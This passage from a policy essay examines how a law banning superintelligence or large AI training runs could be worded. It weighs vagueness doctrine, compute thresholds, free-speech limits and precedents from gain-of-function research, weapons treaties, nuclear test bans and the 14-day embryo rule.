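Judges in England can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so they could not void Sobel's British bill for vagueness, as American judges can with a statute. They can interpret a vague offence narrowly, or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights and leave Parliament to change it. In *R v Rimmington* (2005) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said that people must be able to know what conduct the law forbids before they engage in it.

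The European Court of Human Rights applies much the same principle, but it accepts that a law can be clear enough even if people need a lawyer's advice to understand it. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines without a pharmacist. The definition of a medicine was so loose that French courts had disagreed about products such as vitamin C. The Court still found it clear enough, partly because professionals can be expected to take special care and get advice. By that standard, a large AI company with a legal department and its own evaluators would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen it was breaking the law, though a student with a downloaded model could claim this more easily.

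### What it costs to be clear

A numerical threshold gives the clearest notice of what a law prohibits. According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for its pause but defines its ban only in words. A developer could therefore plan a run to comply with the pause, but would have to guess whether the run complied with the ban. However, the threshold's link to danger is weakening, and the pause would allow a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations whatever it produced.

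A legislature can also let an agency keep a list of what is prohibited. The U.S. Supreme Court notes in McFadden v. United States that officials ordinarily publish a proposal and take comments before they issue a rule updating the schedules of controlled drugs. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could list dangerous abilities in the same way, with a test and a passing score for each, and a similarity clause could cover new variants until the department lists them.

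In *Governing AI R&D*, the most detailed recent study of how American courts might treat AI restrictions, Mark and Scher (2025) warn that rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Anthropic trained three unreleased models in about four months of 2026. At that pace, it would train about 13 more during an 18-month rulemaking. Drug law has a quicker procedure that lets the Attorney General list a drug temporarily to protect public safety. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Touby v. United States* (1991), and Congress could give an AI department a similar power. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to do so expressly, because courts now refuse to find powers of great economic or political importance in vague statutes.

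Advance rulings would let a company describe a planned training run and ask whether it is legal. They would also strengthen the law against a vagueness challenge. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold pipes and other drug accessories, the Supreme Court said it reviews business regulation less strictly for vagueness, partly because a business may be able to ask officials what a rule means. But a ruling covers the plan, and the model may turn out differently. If the ruling still protects the company from prosecution, an official's bad forecast could allow it to build a dangerous system, but without that protection the ruling is of little use. Companies would also have to trust the agency with their best ideas.

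Congress could require knowledge rather than recklessness, as in *McFadden*. That would protect a developer who was honestly surprised by a model's abilities, but also one who had deliberately avoided finding out about them. The ban also wouldn't punish anyone for creating superintelligence by accident.

Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, and the EU uses civil penalties for the AI practices it prohibits. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* objects that the EU's prohibitions apply to selling or using a system but not to developing it, and that companies treat fines as a business cost. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (or €35 million, if that is more). For a company with $20 billion in revenue that is $1.4 billion, which it might well risk for a technology it thought was worth trillions. Courts aren't always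 more lenient when a severe penalty is civil, either. A majority of the justices in *Dimaya* refused to apply a weaker test to deportation just because it is civil, and a company facing the "corporate death penalty" would cite that case.

Congress could combine these remedies by using broad words to give the department power and reserving prison for people who defy a specific order. Tom's Guide reports that the department could already order a dangerous system to be disconnected, modified or made inoperative. An executive who received a letter telling the company to stop a named training run by Friday could hardly complain of vagueness. The weakness is that nobody would face prison for anything done before the letter arrived, so the department would have to learn about a dangerous run while it could still be stopped.

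None of these remedies makes a law narrow. The National Law Review objects that a bill in Tennessee could expose developers to felony charges for training models capable of ordinary chat. The objection is mainly to how much the bill forbids, and a clear bill could forbid just as much. American courts rarely overturn an economic regulation for covering too much, though they are far stricter when a law covers speech.

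### Forbidding a run and forbidding a paper

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, which includes scientists' papers and, arguably, their code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method named Snuffle. The government classed encryption software as a munition and said he needed a licence. A federal court ruled in 1996 that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the Supreme Court could settle the question.

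Later courts have looked at what code does as well as what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting it online. The order targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs rather than anything the code might communicate to a programmer.

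Mark and Scher apply this distinction to AI. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them much as Bernstein's colleagues discussed Snuffle. They don't expect protection for model weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine and that no one can read as an argument. A training run seems even further from speech, since it consists of running processors in a building. Although the developer could reply that it trains a language model to produce language, a limit on operations applies equally whether the model praises or insults the government, so courts would probably apply at most a moderately demanding test. The government would have to show that the limit substantially served an important interest, and preventing a catastrophe is surely one.

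The approval systems that Tegmark and others favour may be harder to defend in court than a plain limit. Mark and Scher say that if a court regards a model's release as speech, a licensing law generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. The last requirement conflicts with Tegmark's central idea that the developer must prove safety. The government might avoid the conflict by showing that the law's tests concern what a model does, such as breaking into computers, and are neutral about what it says. That would be difficult for tests of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because the answer is text.

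A government order not to publish a paper is a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to justify a prior restraint.

The government won one famous order of this kind in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never seen a government document. A judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that free speech is worth nothing to people killed in a nuclear war. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper published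 much of the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

*The Progressive* is the best precedent for suppressing a dangerous AI method, but it is a weak one because the hydrogen bomb's power was already well known in 1979. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative risk, even an existential one, and think the government would need hard evidence. They find *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) more promising. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid even training terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. But that law concerned help given to particular organisations, whereas a paper on efficient attention is addressed to everyone.

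Aaron Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, whose research controls would be especially vulnerable to a vagueness challenge in an American court. Under Article VIII, whether someone may publish a method depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically". Judges demand the most precision when a law restricts speech because, as the Supreme Court said in *Grayned*, people who are unsure what the law forbids will keep silent. Making the rule a treaty wouldn't avoid the problem, since the Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

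Congress would face much less legal risk if it banned large training runs but not the publication of research. But researchers could then keep publishing the more efficient training methods that MIRI wants to suppress, so the limit on the size of runs would have to keep falling.

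## How earlier bans on research and weapons drew their lines

Past bans are better evidence of what works than court rulings, because a court could uphold an imprecise ban that turns out to be useless or strike down one that would have worked. Governments have restricted dangerous virus experiments, chemical and biological weapons, nuclear tests and research on human embryos. In each case, there was no clear natural boundary between what they feared and what they wanted to keep.

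### Viruses made more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as giving bacteria the ability to make insulin for diabetics. The dispute is over experiments that could make a virus more dangerous to people. In 2012 two teams, one led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published papers on versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets through the air. The teams hoped to learn which mutations to look for in nature, while critics feared that such a virus could escape. This case is the closest precedent for a superintelligence moratorium because the same laboratories use much the same methods to track ordinary flu and develop vaccines.

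In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects that officials "reasonably anticipated" would make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible between them, by the respiratory route. (MERS and SARS are coronaviruses that can cause severe pneumonia.) Scientists could keep testing natural viruses unless they could expect the tests to have that effect.

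The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall told Scientific American that this was hard to apply, because viruses mutate all the time and nobody could say how much deliberate mutation was too much. The government said that funding officers and researchers would decide for each grant.

Some of the pause's first effects were odd. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so researchers wanted to adapt the virus to them and then test drugs on the sick mice. The pause covered this work because the adapted virus would be more harmful to mammals, even if it was no more dangerous to people. KBIA (2014), a public radio station, reported that researchers complained the pause was blocking this work during an outbreak, and that the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry said officials had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu. Even specialists described the rule differently. The Congressional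 Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* presents it as a test of what researchers intended, although a scientist can easily anticipate a result without intending it.

The pause allowed exceptions for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. It affected 21 projects, and officials eventually exempted ten of them, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. The definition therefore covered more research than the government wanted to stop, but officials could use exemptions to correct this without rewriting it. The pause did block some research. When it ended in December 2017, Kawaoka said his team would propose experiments it couldn't do during the pause, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The government had planned to end the pause in less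 than a year, but took 38 months.

The review framework that replaced the pause covered research that officials reasonably anticipated would create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a pathogen that scientists had made more transmissible or virulent and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many seriously ill. The framework exempted natural viruses, surveillance and vaccine production. *High-Risk Research* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the health department had reviewed only three proposals by September 2022. Such research may be rare, or funders may have referred too little of it. It is hard to tell which, because the framework gave funders no standard for "reasonably anticipated", and GAO said this allowed subjective and inconsistent readings.

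The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch noticed another weakness in the requirement that researchers show no safer method could answer their question equally well. If the question is whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it, so the researchers would always pass. An AI company could pass the same test by asking whether its new training method works at 10^27 operations.

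The government has changed its definition repeatedly since 2014:

| Year | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Reasonably anticipated to make flu, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No new funding, with exceptions |
| 2017 | Reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Review before funding |
| 2024 | Broad categories of pathogens and experiments | Special review, due to start in May 2025 |
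| 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function research", as an executive order defined it | Funding suspended or ended |
| 2026 | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | No funding |

The 2024 policy replaced a short list of dangerous pathogens with categories that might cover more pathogens (Zimmer and Mueller, *New York Times*, 2024). The policy never had a proper trial. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In June the NIH, the main federal funder of medical research,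 began suspending projects that met the order's definition. The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), covers seven research outcomes, including making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade a vaccine and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund research with a substantial risk of such an outcome, and an independent body must first review research that only has the potential for one. Research has that potential only if experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes anything technically possible but highly unlikely. Sanders and Casar could set a similar minimum likelihood for "could lead to".

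The policy also requires the lead scientist to stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours if a project unexpectedly meets the definition of dangerous research. An AI law could give developers the same duty when a model turns out to be very good at hacking, so that a company that stopped and reported the result would not be guilty of a crime for having built the model.

The argument about wording continues. Lipsitch said that the policy could prove too permissive, too restrictive, or something in between, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) thinks the policy's broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) asks agencies to adopt objective criteria for the definition.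 The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, prefers individual review of doubtful projects, because no list can cover everything biologists will devise.

Worked examples would help with either approach. *Case Studies to Inform Discussions about Defining and Evaluating GoF Studies* (Meyer, Ritterson and colleagues, 2016) describes imaginary projects so that officials could see how a proposed definition would apply. The drafters of an AI ban could likewise publish whether it covers projects such as the efficient attention method and the long memory before anyone risks prison over them.

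The comparison is weakest when a ban carries the threat of prison. The American rules on gain-of-function research work mainly through federal grants, and according to the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation. A government can use vague wording when it is deciding whom to fund, and scientists have to describe the virus and the planned changes when they apply. Frontier AI companies raise their own money, so they don't have to apply for federal grants.

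### Poisons defined by purpose

The treaties against biological and chemical weapons had to cover substances that people also need. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres in 1915. Banning chlorine altogether would have been absurd, but leaving it out of a chemical weapons ban would have left armies free to use it again.

The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons use what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients used to make them) as weapons unless their owner intends them for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose.

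Inspectors can measure quantities. A town that uses 30 million litres of water a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre needs 60 kilograms of chlorine a day, or about 22 tonnes a year. If its waterworks orders 500 tonnes, inspectors should ask what the rest is for.

The chemical treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and where inspectors go. The first includes sarin and other nerve agents with hardly any peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total. The third includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics. But a chemical doesn't have to be on a schedule to count as a weapon under the treaty. In 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent. This use broke the treaty, even though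 Novichoks weren't on any schedule until its members added them to the first in 2019.

Bans that depend on purpose also produce hard cases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 hostages, and over 120 of the hostages died. Governments disagreed about whether this was law enforcement, and it took until 2021 for the treaty's members to decide, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that police may not spray such drugs. American prosecutors used the law that implements the treaty to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox, burning the rival's thumb. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law didn't cover what she did.

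The two treaties have similar definitions but very different records. The Soviet Union joined the biological treaty, which had no inspectors, and then secretly expanded a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The chemical treaty created an inspectorate, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes. Inspection didn't prevent every attack. The inspectorate's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, five years after Syria joined. The treaties' wording can't explain the difference between their records, but inspection probably explains a good part of it.

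An AI law could combine a broad clause with a list, as American drug law also does. But the purpose test would work poorly for AI. A drum of sarin has one plausible use, whereas the same frontier model can tutor a child, write a company's software and help design its own successor. Limits on quantity would help little, because anyone with one copy of the weights can make many more. The people most likely to build a superintelligence would also say, sincerely, that they wanted it for a peaceful purpose such as curing diseases.

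### Nuclear explosions without a definition

Nuclear explosives raised much the same difficulty, and negotiators chose not to distinguish between explosions by purpose. American and Soviet engineers had tried using nuclear explosions to move earth and release natural gas, and India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as peaceful. But a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion".

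The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion. Weapons scientists can compress plutonium with conventional explosives so gently that no self-sustaining chain reaction begins, or they can let one begin and stop almost at once. The nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt very small explosions but couldn't agree on a limit, with proposals ranging from the equivalent of about two kilograms of TNT to ten tonnes or more. They eventually settled on zero, but didn't write that into the treaty. The United States takes zero to mean no self-sustaining chain reaction. Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia of tests that break this standard, which Russia denies. The treaty's monitoring network can't settle the dispute, because it was designed to detect explosions of about a kiloton, or 1,000 tonnes of TNT.

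An earlier treaty did have a number. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. That limit was exact but hard to check. Seismologists estimated an explosion's yield from its magnitude, which rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield. The rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada did, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. An error of 0.3 in magnitude changes the estimate by a factor of

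10^(0.3/0.75) ≈ 2.5,

so a lawful test of 100 kilotons could look like an illegal one of 250. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, and many seismologists blamed the rock. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its own test site.

The exact limit also restrained the two countries less than the undefined one. They carried out hundreds more tests after agreeing to the 150-kiloton limit. From 1999 to 2025, only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear device, even though the 1996 treaty has never formally taken effect because the United States, China and several others haven't ratified it. Part of the decline in testing is due to the end of the Cold War and to computer simulation, which helps the nuclear powers maintain their weapons without testing them.

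An AI moratorium could forbid large training runs regardless of the model's purpose, as test bans forbid nuclear explosions. Research on components could continue, as weapons research did. But seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion thousands of kilometres away, while a data centre training a large model looks from outside like any other busy data centre. Countries can also tolerate a dispute over nuclear tests with a yield of about a kilogram of TNT, because tests that small have limited military use, whereas an AI just below a limit may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

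### Embryos and the fourteenth day

The best-known limit on embryo research comes from a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended in 1984 that scientists keep no human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this limit law in 1990. By about day 14 the primitive streak has appeared, a faint band of cells that shows where the body will form, and after that an embryo can hardly ever split into twins. These are reasons to set the limit near day 14, but an embryo develops gradually, and the committee could have defended a later stage, such as the start of the nervous system. Warnock wanted a fixed number because anyone can count days, and the resulting limit, like a compute ceiling, is somewhat arbitrary but clear.

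Researchers had good reason to accept the 14-day limit on embryo research. In 1985 a bill to ban nearly all such research had won a large majority in an early vote in the House of Commons, and a strict limit helped persuade Parliament to allow it. For decades the limit hardly restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos growing for 12 or 13 days and then ended the experiments because of the rule. Since then, many scientists have asked for more time, and Britain's fertility regulator has supported an extension to 28 days.

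The 1990 Act's definition of an embryo was disputed before its 14-day limit was. The Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 without fertilisation. In 2001 a judge ruled that the Act didn't apply to cloned human embryos, and Parliament quickly made it a crime to place one in a womb. Two years later the House of Lords held that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to regulate live human embryos however scientists made them.

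Time limits are harder to apply to embryo models, which are embryo-like structures that scientists grow from stem cells without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported one that resembled a 14-day embryo after only about eight days of growth. These models have no fertilisation date to count from, and a 14-day limit counted from the first day in the dish would let such a model grow for another six days. British law does not generally treat these models as embryos, but an Australian regulator decided in 2021 that some of them count as embryos. In 2024 British scientists published a voluntary code that sets no single time limit and has a committee review each project.

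A compute ceiling would run into this kind of trouble much sooner. Human embryos reach the primitive streak at about the same age as they did in 1990, so the 14-day limit still stops research at the same stage of development. But a limit of 10^25 operations allows more capable models every year as training methods improve. Developers could also use distillation to reach the same capability with fewer operations, by training on a larger model's answers, much as an embryo model can reach the same stage in fewer days.

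### What made the lines hold

A ban is easier to check if the forbidden act leaves something that an outsider can find, such as a tank of nerve agent or an embryo in an incubator on day 15. The 2026 policy on viruses applies the same idea by generally letting federally funded scientists design a dangerous virus on a computer but not make one in the laboratory. AI has no separate laboratory step, because the finished computation is itself the dangerous thing. The nearest equivalents are a large training run and the use of a new model to design its successor, but an inspector would need to be inside the company to see either clearly.

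Most of these bans also suited the people they restrained. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because its generals doubted the weapons were much use. A test ban suited countries that had already carried out hundreds of tests and wanted to keep their lead over countries that had carried out none. The leading AI companies have far more to lose from a moratorium. Some of their heads have still called for a slower pace, and fear of losing control could give rival countries a common interest in stopping, though people who put the risk as low as Ball does won't feel that fear.

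Someone also has to be able to revise the definition, and past revisions have been slow. The chemical treaty's members took about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to list the Novichoks, and Parliament didn't rewrite the British definition of an embryo until 2008. A compute limit left unchanged for even 20 months would become much too loose, because training methods keep improving. An AI regulator would need emergency powers or a general clause that already covered the new case, as the chemical treaty's did in 2018.

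Vagueness does the least harm when the doubtful cases are also the least dangerous. The test ban is vague about explosions the size of a firework, the chemical treaty is vaguest about which chemicals police may spray, and an embryo on day 15 endangers nobody. But a virus experiment that officials can't classify may be the one that starts a pandemic, and an AI project that nobody can classify might be just as dangerous. In such cases, officials can make doubtful projects wait until a reviewer clears them, as the 2026 policy does for federally funded biology, although this will also delay some useful and safe work.
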